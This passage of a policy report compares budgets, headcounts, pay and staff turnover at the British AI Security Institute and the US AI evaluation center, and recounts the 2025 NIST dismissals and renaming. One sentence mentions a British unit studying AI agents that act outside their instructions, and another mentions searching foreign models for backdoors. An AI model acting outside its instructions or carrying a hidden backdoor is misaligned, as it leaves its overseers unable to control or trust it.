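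Each comparison used a base that suited its date. Transformer was writing in FY2026, when the center still had the loan. By November, a new fiscal year had begun and the two-year loan had ended, so $10 million was the better figure. Quoting "six times" for late 2026 therefore understates the difference in current funding.

On October 24, 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the British institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives no period for this sum, although it does for others, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for an institute for AI economics and £10 million per year for research on jobs. The Budget repeated the £120 million, and Professional Security (2026) also reports it without a period.

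The institute's annual budget depends heavily on how many years the £120 million covers, which is not stated. If the government spends it all in one year, the budget will nearly triple for that year. Spread over three years, it adds £40 million a year, an increase of roughly 60%, and over four years it adds £30 million a year. Three or four years seems more likely because the institute mainly pays salaries, but this is a guess.

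On the three-year assumption, the British institute would have the equivalent of $133 million to $144 million a year. That is about five times the $27 million the White House has requested for the US center, and about 14 times the $10 million the center now operates on.

The institute's £120 million is also best counted separately from the rest of the British package. The government announced £165 million for biosecurity at the same time, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and the Budget added £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that act outside their instructions. Both deal with risks that the institute studies, but the government listed them separately.

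### Other institutes

Most governments announce a total for several years, not an annual budget. The table divides each total evenly across the years, although actual spending usually starts low and rises as an institute hires. It shows the sums that governments announced at or near the start and leaves out any later additions.

| Institute | Sum announced | Year of announcement | Period | Average per year |
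|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million | 2024 | Five years | C$10 million |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | 2025 | Four years | About A$7.5 million |
| Singapore | S$50 million, for the Digital Trust Centre | 2022 | Five years | S$10 million |
| India | ₹204.6 million, for the "safe and trusted AI" part of a national programme | 2024 | Five years | About ₹41 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, as initial funding | 2024 | No fixed period | No yearly figure |
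| Japan | Within the budget of the Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | – | – |
| South Korea | Within the budget of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | – | – | – |
| France | Within the budgets of the public bodies it coordinates | – | – | – |

The Canadian, Australian and Singaporean budgets each average less than US$10 million, so the US center's budget is small compared with the British institute's but typical of the others. India's averages around US$500,000.

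The budgets pay for different things. Singapore's budget predates the centre's role as an AI safety institute and also covers research on privacy and other kinds of digital trust. India's supports the institute and a range of university projects. The EU AI Office enforces a law, so it needs lawyers and case handlers that the other bodies don't.

When an institute has no separate budget, as in Japan, South Korea and France, its funders can shrink it without anyone announcing a cut.

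### What the ratios leave out

A ratio of two institutes' budgets compares only the money that passes through their own accounts. Computing power is probably the largest omission. The British institute has priority use of supercomputers that another part of government bought. A US center without similar access would have to rent the same capacity out of its $10 million.

Companies can also contribute in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting into the lab. If an AI safety institute accepted gifts on that scale, its budget would be a poor measure of what it could do. Much of its capacity would also come from the companies whose models it tests.

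Grants distort the comparison in the other direction. Money that an institute passes on to universities or companies counts towards its budget but adds nothing to its in-house capacity. The British institute funds outside research, and the US center would do so under the chip-security program in the House text. Such grants may be worthwhile, but they mean that an institute with twice the budget does not necessarily do twice as much testing.

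Other organisations pay some of the people who work on evaluations. IFP notes that American agencies can lend staff to the center without seeking reimbursement for their salaries, and that the center will probably work with the homeland security or energy departments on tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge. Agencies can also pay the center for evaluations, which would give it income beyond its appropriation. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, whose experts are paid from a separate budget. Host organisations may also cover buildings, security and personnel offices, and they differ in how much of this they charge to the institute.

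The institutes' own budgets are the better basis for comparing funding for frontier model testing, which is the main work the two bodies share. The two countries divide standards work differently, so one could argue for counting NIST's other AI research in the US total. That total would then be $55 million, and the British institute would have only about one and a half times as much. A fair comparison would also have to count what Britain spends on AI standards and measurement outside its institute, which would widen the gap again.

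IFP also compares the budgets as shares of all government spending. If the United States devoted the same share of its budget to its center as Britain does to its institute, the center would receive $850 million a year, 85 times its appropriation. This is a fair measure of how much priority each government gives the work, but a poor guide to how much money the work needs, because a careful test of a frontier model costs about the same in either country. IFP estimated that the tasks the administration has given the center would cost $84 million a year, about what the British institute has now.

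## Recruiting, paying and keeping technical staff

An AI safety institute competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests, and those companies pay more than any government does. Even so, Britain has hired more than 100 technical specialists. The US center probably has about 30 people in all, and at the end of September 2026 none of its teams was hiring.

### Headcounts

| Body | Staff | Date | Who the figure covers |
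|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 | By July 2026 | Technical staff |
| UK AISI | Roughly 100 | May 2026 | Employees, in a newspaper's count |
| US center | About a dozen | 2024 | All staff |
| US center | About 30 (estimate) | July 2026 | All staff |
| NIST, all AI work | Equivalent of 82 full-time employees (planned) | FY2026 | Federal employees |

The UK AI Security Institute has policy, strategy and operations teams as well as technical staff, so its total headcount must be higher than the figure in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which may count only technical staff.

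The American number is less certain because NIST's budget does not list the center's staff separately. In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the British institute had more than three times as many people. If the British total was about 100, the US center had at most 33, but it could have had more if Transformer also counted the British policy and operations teams. The center's budget suggests a similar size. Its $15 million for FY2026 would have paid for about 40 people at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, with nothing left for computers or contracts. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has since lost staff but gives no number.

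NIST planned to have 82 full-time equivalents working on AI in FY2026, 15 more than the year before, while every other research program in its laboratory account lost posts. The 82 include staff who work on AI elsewhere in the agency, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the center's size than as an estimate of it.

The table omits the Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office's safety unit because no current figure was available to compare with the British one. All three are part of larger organisations, so any headcount would also depend on how many of the host's researchers and officials are included.

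### Pay

Britain's AI Security Institute pays its specialists a civil service salary plus a technical allowance of about the same size. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* (2026), a job advertisement the institute published in March, lists pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000. A researcher at the top level receives a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The next level down has the same base salary, so the institute can raise a senior researcher's pay by increasing only the allowance. This saves the government money, because its 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. For someone on £145,000, it contributes about £19,900 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution applied to total pay.

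NIST pays its scientists in broad bands instead of the 15 grades of the ordinary federal scale. In its FY2027 request, it budgeted $143,913 for each new scientist or engineer in Band IV and $169,279 in Band V. Congress has not funded these posts, but the figures are a fair guide to what the center can offer.

| Employer and grade | Salary | In dollars, at $1.33 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $86,000–$100,000 |
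| UK AISI, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $113,000–$126,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $140,000–$153,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $166,000–$180,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 7 | £145,000 | $193,000 |
| US center, Band IV | – | $143,913 |
| US center, Band V | – | $169,279 |
| Top of the ordinary federal scale, Washington, 2025 | – | $195,200 |

The British institute's top salary is almost the same as the top of the ordinary American scale. Technology companies generally pay much more in San Francisco, where the US center has one of its two offices, than in London, so the British salary is more competitive in its local market.

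Both offers are far below what the most sought-after researchers can earn. The New York Times reported that many of the British staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A package of $2 million is more than ten times the top British salary. No civil service allowance is likely to close that gap, though a junior engineer probably gives up much less.

The British institute therefore advertises other benefits, including access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product. These have attracted some people with good alternatives, such as Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He leads a red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. The US center can also offer early access to models, as well as national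 security work. But it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, which makes it less attractive to scientists whose next job depends on published work.

### Hiring outside the normal process

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee in July 2026 that the experts the center needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wanted the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", fixed periods of public service between other jobs, and said this required resources. Some British staff use the same phrase for their own time in government.

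A larger appropriation would let the center hire more people, but the center would still need special legal authority to pay any of them above the federal limits. IFP recommends using such authorities for senior researchers and team leads. NIST can appoint people to senior scientific posts, which have a higher pay ceiling, or use the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs outside the standard competitive process. NIST also has its own power to hire staff with critical expertise outside the normal process. That power was due to lapse in 2027, according to a summary of the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

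The center can also use staff employed by other organizations. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some nonprofits may lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four, but companies may not. Other agencies can also lend staff, and one of the center's teams takes part in a National Academies research associateship program. The British institute also takes staff on secondment from other employers.

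Secondments cost the institute less than hiring and bring in knowledge it lacks. But the home employer can usually recall its staff, and a university researcher on a two-year loan may leave soon after learning how the institute works.

In December 2025 the US center invited experts to join as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofit organisations, according to *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). It was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists, and specialists in measuring how AI systems perform in real workplaces.

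By September 30, 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page listed all six of the center's teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST gives no reason, but uncertain funding is a likely one, since the center's two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund ended that day and Congress had not settled the next year's budget. The center also had no permanent director.

Nationality rules also favor Britain. Employees of the US center must work in person and be American citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers at American universities and companies. The British institute can offer jobs to applicants of any nationality, but some struggle to get security clearance because the process is long and can exclude experts without many years of residence in the UK. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within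 the UK government* that this can prevent them from sharing what they know in classified settings.

Wallich also said that the civil service's rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and that recruiters who follow its standard practices can miss specialised talent. His examples were fixed interview formats and hiding candidates' names to reduce bias. Published work is often the best evidence of skill in this field, and a panel that doesn't know who a candidate is can't easily look up their work.

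The institute has found ways around some of these rules. It has tried "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep interviews and oversight. Research Professional News reported that in May 2024 a parliamentary committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let it hire the staff it needed.

### How many people $10 million pays for

The number of people a budget can support is the money left after other spending, divided by the full cost of one employee. That cost includes benefits and usually a share of office space, equipment and administration, so it is well above the salary. Three published sources give different values for NIST:

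| Basis for the cost of one employee | Cost per year | $10 million, all on staff | $10 million, one-third on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits in NIST's FY2027 request | $203,000 | 49 people | 32 people |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2025 | $270,000 | 37 people | 24 people |
| IFP, 2026 | $350,000 | 28 people | 19 people |

NIST's figure is its planned spending on pay and benefits for the new posts, divided by 25 full-time-equivalent employees. It leaves out most other costs, so 49 people is unrealistic. The middle figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024), an estimate for a bill that would have had NIST write voluntary AI guidelines. The office expected the work to need one person, at an average cost of $270,000 in 2025.

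IFP multiplied the top salary on the ordinary federal scale, $195,200, by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. Its figure is probably the best of the three for a group of senior technical staff, though IFP notes that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of the most senior scientists.

On IFP's figure, $10 million would pay for 28 people, or 19 if the center spends a third of the money on computing. IFP assumes one manager or support employee for every six to ten technical employees, so 16 or 17 of the 19 would be technical. The center's six teams would then average fewer than three technical people each, for work that includes cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents, and agreements with developers.

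Spending a third of the budget on computing is high compared with IFP's plan, which sets aside about 7%. But some tests need many long runs of a model, so a center without free use of a public supercomputer may have to spend more than IFP expects.

NIST's request also shows that most of the money for new posts would go to things other than pay. The agency asked for $16.1 million and 34 posts, 29 of them for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists. Pay and benefits would take $5.1 million in the first year. The rest includes $3.0 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for outside services and $1.8 million for equipment. The full request comes to $472,000 per post, and at that rate $10 million would support 21 posts.

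The loan that ended in September 2026 was worth about $5 million a year to the center, enough to cover the full cost of 14 people using IFP's figure. It may have paid for contracts or computing instead of permanent staff, so the center won't necessarily lose 14 people. But it would then have to stop that work or find the money elsewhere in its budget.

### How long people stay and what leaves with them

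The evidence on how long specialists stay comes from individual cases. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed five people to lead the new American institute. One of them, Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety (Cooper 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). He was still in that job in July 2026, after a change of president and the institute's first change of name. Wallich has left the British institute for the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, where he manages a fellowship for AI safety researchers.

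Leadership turnover has been faster. The US center lost its third head in about a year when Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In Britain, Adam Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, but by September 7 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) was addressing correspondence to Henry de Zoete as director.

Promotion or transfer can also take people away from testing. In October 2026 the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They make up about a tenth of a staff of 30, and probably a larger share of the staff who can run a project.

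When a specialist leaves, the institute keeps the written tests and the computer code. IFP expects a well-built set of tests to last many years before it needs major changes, which would limit the harm from departures. That seems optimistic for tests of frontier models, because evaluators learn little from a test once every new model passes it.

Skill in using the tests is hard to replace. A model's score depends on the software and instructions around it, so testers have to experiment to find out what the model can do. They read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. A new employee with the same code may get a lower score from the same model and wrongly conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is.

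When employees leave, an institute also loses their security clearances and the trust they have built with developers. A replacement without clearance can't work on tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons. The agreements with developers remain in force, but the developers' engineers have to get used to someone new. Davies described a routine in which his team reports a weakness and the company tries to fix it, then reports back. Such exchanges are probably slower when the two sides don't know each other.

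Replacing staff takes months even when an institute is free to hire. NIST assumed that its new posts would be vacant for a quarter of their first year, so it counted 34 posts as 25 full-time employees. Clearance and training can add to the delay.

If each specialist stays for two years, the post then stands empty for three months, and the successor needs three months to become fully useful, the institute loses six months of work in every 27, or 22% of its capacity. With four-year stays, the loss falls to 12%. For a staff of 30, the difference is about three full-time people. Tours of duty bring in people with recent experience, but a small institute that relies on them needs some long-serving staff to train each new group.

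While the US center is not hiring, it has no planned date for replacing people who leave. The remaining staff must take over their work or drop it.

### Conflicts of interest

A tester who comes from an AI company may still own its shares or feel loyal to former colleagues. One who hopes to join a company later has a reason not to offend it. Testers also see unreleased models from several competing companies, so anyone who leaves the institute to join one of them takes knowledge of its rivals' models with them.

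Shares are the easiest of these problems to deal with, but selling them can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all". Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion, a gain that few engineers would give up for a government salary.

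Under the main US conflict-of-interest statute, it is a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. American law does not require every employee to sell their investments. Ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year. After leaving government, officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they handled. In Britain, civil servants may need permission for certain outside jobs for up to two years after they leave.

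These rules work less well in a small institute. A large regulator can reassign a case, but a team of three may have only one person who can run a particular test. There are also few frontier developers, so an employee who must stay away from OpenAI's models for a year misses a large part of the center's work. Some of the laws may not cover guest researchers who are not federal employees, so the center has to cover them in its own agreements.

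Waiting periods do not stop staff from hoping for a future job in industry. Someone who expects to return to the industry in two years may soften a finding without realizing it, even if they have not spoken to any employer. The pay gap makes this worse, since people who take a large pay cut are more likely to see government work as temporary.

Governments can also react too strongly to a connection with industry. The White House removed Collin Burns as head of the US center in April 2026 after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Other officials could have handled Anthropic's models for a time instead. A general ban on such backgrounds would also have excluded Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, and several leaders of the British institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer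 in May 2026, had led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

For some tasks, defenders of hiring from industry are largely right that nobody else has the skills. People learn to get the most out of a frontier model mainly by working with one, and few places outside the companies offer that experience. But the center's recruitment list also included biologists, cyber experts and measurement scientists, many of whom have never worked for an AI company. Beaumont came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. None of the five American leaders appointed in 2024 came directly from a frontier developer. Christiano had worked at one, but founded a nonprofit before his appointment.

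An institute can use former company staff to design and run tests while giving others a say in how to interpret the results. It can also have a second tester with no tie to the developer repeat the most important tests. Both precautions take extra staff time, which a center with 16 or 17 technical people can seldom spare.

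## The planned dismissals of February 2025 and what followed

On February 19, 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss its probationary employees, who are in the first year or two of an appointment and have weaker protection against dismissal. Most of the US AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation. On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 people, about a seventh of the number first reported, and probably none of them worked at the institute. But more than 700 people left NIST in 2025, most of them without being dismissed.

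### The first reports

The plan became public through leaks. In Axios' *Scoop*, unnamed sources said that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to go. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number at as many as about 500. Some employees had heard that day that they would lose their jobs, but officials had not yet settled the final number. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted", while Bloomberg wrote only that its staff could face cuts.

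NIST had about 3,400 employees (Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025)), so the plan covered about 15% of them. FDD (2025), a Washington national security think tank, described the plan as a 20% cut affecting up to 500 people, but 500 people would be 20% of NIST only if it had 2,500 employees. The 20% probably comes from a target for the whole Commerce Department, which 22 House members cited in a letter that spring (the Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney's *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues* (2025)).

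The largest losses would have been in CHIPS for America, the NIST program that distributes money under a 2022 law to bring semiconductor manufacturing to the United States. Axios reported that the program would lose 57% of the staff in its office for manufacturing incentives, which was responsible for $39 billion, and 67% of the staff in its research and development office, which was responsible for $11 billion. Another 74 of the 497 were postdoctoral researchers, scientists on short appointments after their doctorates.

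Neither outlet said how many of the 497 posts were at the AI institute. The institute had about a dozen staff in 2024 and an estimated 30 in mid-2026. If its size in February 2025 was in between, it accounted for at most 2% to 6% of the posts. It was prominent in the coverage because of its work and because the plan threatened nearly the whole institute.

### Why length of service exposed the institute

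New employees in ordinary civil service posts usually serve one year on probation, and many of those in the excepted service serve two. During that time, an agency can dismiss them with little procedure, and they have few rights of appeal. Recently promoted employees can be on probation too. Probationary employees are the easiest to remove when a government wants to shrink its workforce quickly.

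The harm to a particular office then depends mainly on how recently it hired its staff. Suppose an old laboratory and a new institute each employ 30 people. People stay at the laboratory for 15 years on average, so it hires two a year to replace those who leave. The institute opened 15 months ago and has hired two people a month since.

| | Old laboratory | New institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 30 | 30 |
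| On probation, if it lasts one year | 2 (7%) | 24 (80%) |
| On probation, if it lasts two years | 4 (13%) | 30 (100%) |
| Left after dismissals, one-year rule | 28 | 6 |
| Left after dismissals, two-year rule | 26 | 0 |

The laboratory can reassign the work of two or four people, but the institute would have to stop most of its tests. Under the two-year rule, the institute would also have nobody left to hand over the files.

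The real institute was close to this example. Commerce Secretary Raimondo had announced it 15 months earlier, and the five leaders her department appointed in April 2024 had been in their posts for ten months. Staff who had come from other government jobs might already have completed probation, which may be why press reports said that "most" of the staff, rather than all, were at risk of dismissal.

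An institute that relies on two-year tours of duty will always have about half its staff in their first year, so it would be nearly as exposed to a cut of this kind in its tenth year as in its second.

The rule alone explains why the institute was at risk, so the plan is weak evidence that anyone chose the institute because of its work on AI safety. Axios (2025) raised both explanations the day after the first reports and left the question open. The CHIPS offices, which had nothing to do with AI safety, were also new and faced heavy losses. But both programs dated from the Biden administration, and the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had promised to review them.

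### From 497 to 73

NIST dismissed 73 people on Monday, March 3, of whom 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and 31 elsewhere in the agency. Axios (2025) reported that they included no technical staff, and that NIST had kept some CHIPS employees because it was still paying out money to companies.

Nobody published a count of dismissals at the AI institute, but two reports together suggest that it lost no one. The previous week, people familiar with the plan had told Axios (2025) that NIST might spare technical staff, including everyone at the institute. If the dismissals did spare all technical staff, no one at the institute was dismissed. This conclusion is likely but not established, because both reports relied on unnamed sources.

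It is also unclear why the number fell so far. Sources told Axios that three Republican senators, Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had objected to gutting NIST. Officials may have realised that they needed some of the people on the list, as other agencies did when they asked dismissed staff to return. A court ruling on February 27 had also made mass dismissals legally riskier.

### What the courts did

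In that ruling, a federal judge in California, William Alsup, found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, could not order other agencies to dismiss their staff. OPM then revised its guidance to state that it was not requiring dismissals. The ruling concerned six departments and agencies, which did not include the Commerce Department. "NIST apparently doesn’t believe the court order applies to it," one dismissed employee said, as quoted in Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025).

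A second case, filed in Maryland on March 6 by a group of states, did cover NIST. The states argued that agencies had carried out mass layoffs without giving states the notice the law required. A week later the judge, James Bredar, temporarily ordered the agencies to reinstate the people they had dismissed, including those at NIST, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). In response, the administration put more than 25,000 people across the government on paid leave instead of returning them to work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Freed to Fire Federal Workers as Court Pauses Hold* (2025).

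Bredar issued a longer-lasting order on April 1 but limited it to people who lived or worked in Washington or the 19 states that had sued. Most of NIST's federal staff work at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, so the order probably still covered most of the 73.

On April 8 the Supreme Court suspended a reinstatement order in the California case, and on April 9 an appeals court suspended Bredar's order, which had lasted eight days. After that, The Hill reported, no court order required the administration to take anyone back. In September the appeals court told Bredar to dismiss the states' case (Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025)).

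These decisions were based on standing, the rule that only someone with a sufficient injury of their own may bring a case. The Supreme Court found that the nonprofit organisations before it lacked standing, and the appeals court found the same of the states. Neither court held that the dismissals were lawful. Another ruling eventually found them illegal but did not require agencies to reinstate many of the dismissed workers, according to Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*. Some workers at science agencies were dismissed and reinstated several times, and some did not return to work until December.

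It is unclear how many of the 73 probationary employees dismissed from NIST returned permanently. The litigation won them some weeks of pay, but it showed that probationary staff can't rely on the courts to save their jobs. A specialist with an offer from an AI company would have had little reason to wait for the litigation to end.

### How NIST shrank anyway

NIST lost 17% of its workforce in 2025, according to Zhang's analysis of personnel data, while the whole federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10%. More than 700 people left the agency, over 200 more than planned in February.

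| How they left | People | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred resignation | About 80 | 11% |
| Dismissal on probation, March 3 | 73, less any who returned | Up to 10% |
| Formal layoffs | None | 0% |
| Other resignations, retirements and departures | About 550 or more | At least 78% |

Under the deferred resignation program, which began in January 2025, employees who agreed to resign received full pay until September 30, or until the end of the year if they were eligible to retire. The program accounted for 63% of departures at NASA, so NIST's 11% is unusually low. The data may not yet include everyone who accepted the offer, so NIST's true share could be somewhat higher.

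The administration also planned formal layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force. It told agencies to submit plans in March and April 2025 and to hire no more than one person for every four who left. During the government shutdown that autumn, the Energy, Commerce and Health departments together sent about 1,300 layoff notices. A court temporarily blocked the notices, and the law that reopened the government then blocked them until February 2026. NIST completed no layoffs in 2025.

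A hiring freeze made it hard to replace the staff who left. President Trump imposed it in January 2025, and a year later it had no end date. At each of the main science agencies, new hires made up no more than 2% of staff. An agency can normally replace hundreds of people who resign over a year, but NIST mostly could not. The freeze allowed exceptions for national security posts, which may explain why the AI center could advertise for specialists in December 2025.

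The people who left voluntarily were probably not on the February list. Dismissing probationary staff removes the newest employees, whereas buyouts, uncertainty and threats of layoffs are more likely to push out people who can retire on a pension or easily find another job. Those people often have the experience that new staff need.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works on computer security and AI measurement, lost nearly a quarter of its staff in a year. Its director, Kevin Stine, told an advisory board in early 2026 that about 89 people had left and 289 remained. He said the laboratory would still give adequate resources to emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). AI falls into both categories. The AI center seems to have grown while the rest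 of NIST shrank, if the headcount estimates for 2024 and 2026 are right.

### A new name and a new mission

The institute had little senior leadership to protect its staff from the planned dismissals. Laurie Locascio had stepped down as director of NIST at the start of 2025, and Trump had not yet nominated a successor. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced her departure in early February, about two weeks before the dismissal plan became public. She wrote on LinkedIn that no other group in the US government could match her staff's technical skill.

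The institute's staff were also not invited to the AI Action Summit in Paris that month. Vice President JD Vance, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

The institute's role as the government's primary contact with AI developers for voluntary testing was also under review. Biden had assigned it that role in a national security memorandum, and Trump ordered a review of all such memoranda from the Biden years, due by March 6.

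Some members of Congress had already proposed keeping the institute but dropping "safety" from its name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said in February 2025 that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Senator Young was willing to change the name in his own bill to meet colleagues' concerns. Lutnick acted before Congress did, announcing on June 3 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his department published a new list of tasks.

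The table takes its description of these tasks from Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* and compares them with the institute's founding announcement and early work, and with Biden's memorandum.

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | For the safety, security and testing of models | Voluntary standards for the security of AI systems, especially against cyber, biological and chemical threats |
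| Work with developers | Government's primary contact for voluntary testing before and after release | Industry's primary contact for testing and joint research |
| Purpose of tests | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Finding capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Testing what they can do, tracking who uses them, and searching for backdoors |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
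| Outside researchers | Test environments for studying risks | Not listed |
| Other countries | Joint work with other institutes | Guarding against what the administration considers excessive foreign regulation |

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone make a system act against its user's interests. Searching for one requires mostly the same skills as other security testing, so the center did not need a different kind of tester for its new work on foreign models.

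The main work with developers continued, still on a voluntary basis, but the purpose of the tests changed more. NIST uses "trustworthiness" to cover fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety and security, and the new list keeps mainly the security part. The list also omits AI-generated content, though NIST's laboratories could continue work on it elsewhere.

Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Investing News Network called it a "sharp ideological divergence". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in MacKenzie's report for the group, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's description is more accurate for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but the change was a real break for researchers who wanted government help with privacy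 or bias in AI systems.

### Savings, burdens and foreign models

The administration defended its government-wide cuts as a way to save money and make agencies more efficient. In a memo on February 26, its budget director, Russell Vought, asked for "the highest-quality, most efficient delivery" of legally required functions. No statute established the AI institute, so an agency that applied this standard strictly could have closed it first.

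The planned dismissals would have saved a modest share of NIST's budget, and cutting the whole institute would have saved very little. NIST later budgeted about $203,000 a year in pay and benefits for each new employee in its AI program. At that rate, cutting the 497 posts would save about $100 million a year, or 9% of the agency's 2025 budget. That estimate is probably too high, because postdoctoral researchers earn less than senior specialists. At the same rate, dismissing the 73 people who actually lost their jobs would save about $15 million a year, and cutting an institute of 30 people would save about $6 million, or half of one percent of NIST's budget.

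House Science Committee Democrats (2025) argued that even these savings would not return money to taxpayers, because Congress had already appropriated it. They added that NIST would break the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits the executive branch's power to withhold appropriated money, if it cut so many staff that it could not function. They were right that dismissals alone do not reduce an appropriation, but an agency may spend the money on other permitted work, and a smaller staff can help justify a smaller budget request the next year.

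A NIST program that validates encryption products for government use cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026, despite recently losing staff. The program's manager, David Hawes, said the queue would be even shorter if they had stayed. Junior staff used to do much of the document review, and NIST hopes to automate part of it. The administration can fairly say that some offices coped with fewer people, but it can't fairly credit the cuts with making this program faster.

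Republican critics of the institute were more concerned about regulation than about cost. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked Young's bill in 2024 because he thought it would let the Biden administration over-regulate AI. In February 2025 his spokesperson said that the institute was based on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" Lutnick made a similar point when he renamed the institute in June, promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

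But the institute's standards were not legally binding. Its agreements were voluntary, and Axios' sources said no company had withdrawn from its commitments by late February. In March, leading technology trade associations wrote to Lutnick, warning that downsizing NIST would harm American leadership in AI (FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*). Cruz's concern makes more sense as a worry about the future, because legislatures can make voluntary standards mandatory. That is a stronger reason to watch what legislators do with the standards than to dismiss the people who test models.

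The administration's best argument was for a closer focus on security and foreign competition, but this counted against the dismissals planned in February, because the Commerce Department's new mission required testing that the institute's staff could do. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI app whose technical quality alarmed officials in Washington. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Biden, pointed out that even an administration with a different policy would need expert staff to carry it out.

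On May 23, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China urged Lutnick in a letter to give the institute a larger role in tracking Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Select Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role*, 2025). Eleven days later, the renamed center's list of tasks included foreign models. The department had probably drafted much of that list already, so the letter may have done little more than confirm that the idea had support in Congress.

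### What the critics predicted

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, objected to choosing whom to dismiss by length of service. He argued that because the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, most of its experts on catastrophic risk were new hires from the private sector. Dismissing them, he said, would save little and would remove the people best able to recognise when AI could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. He asked the administration to make exceptions (Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025)).

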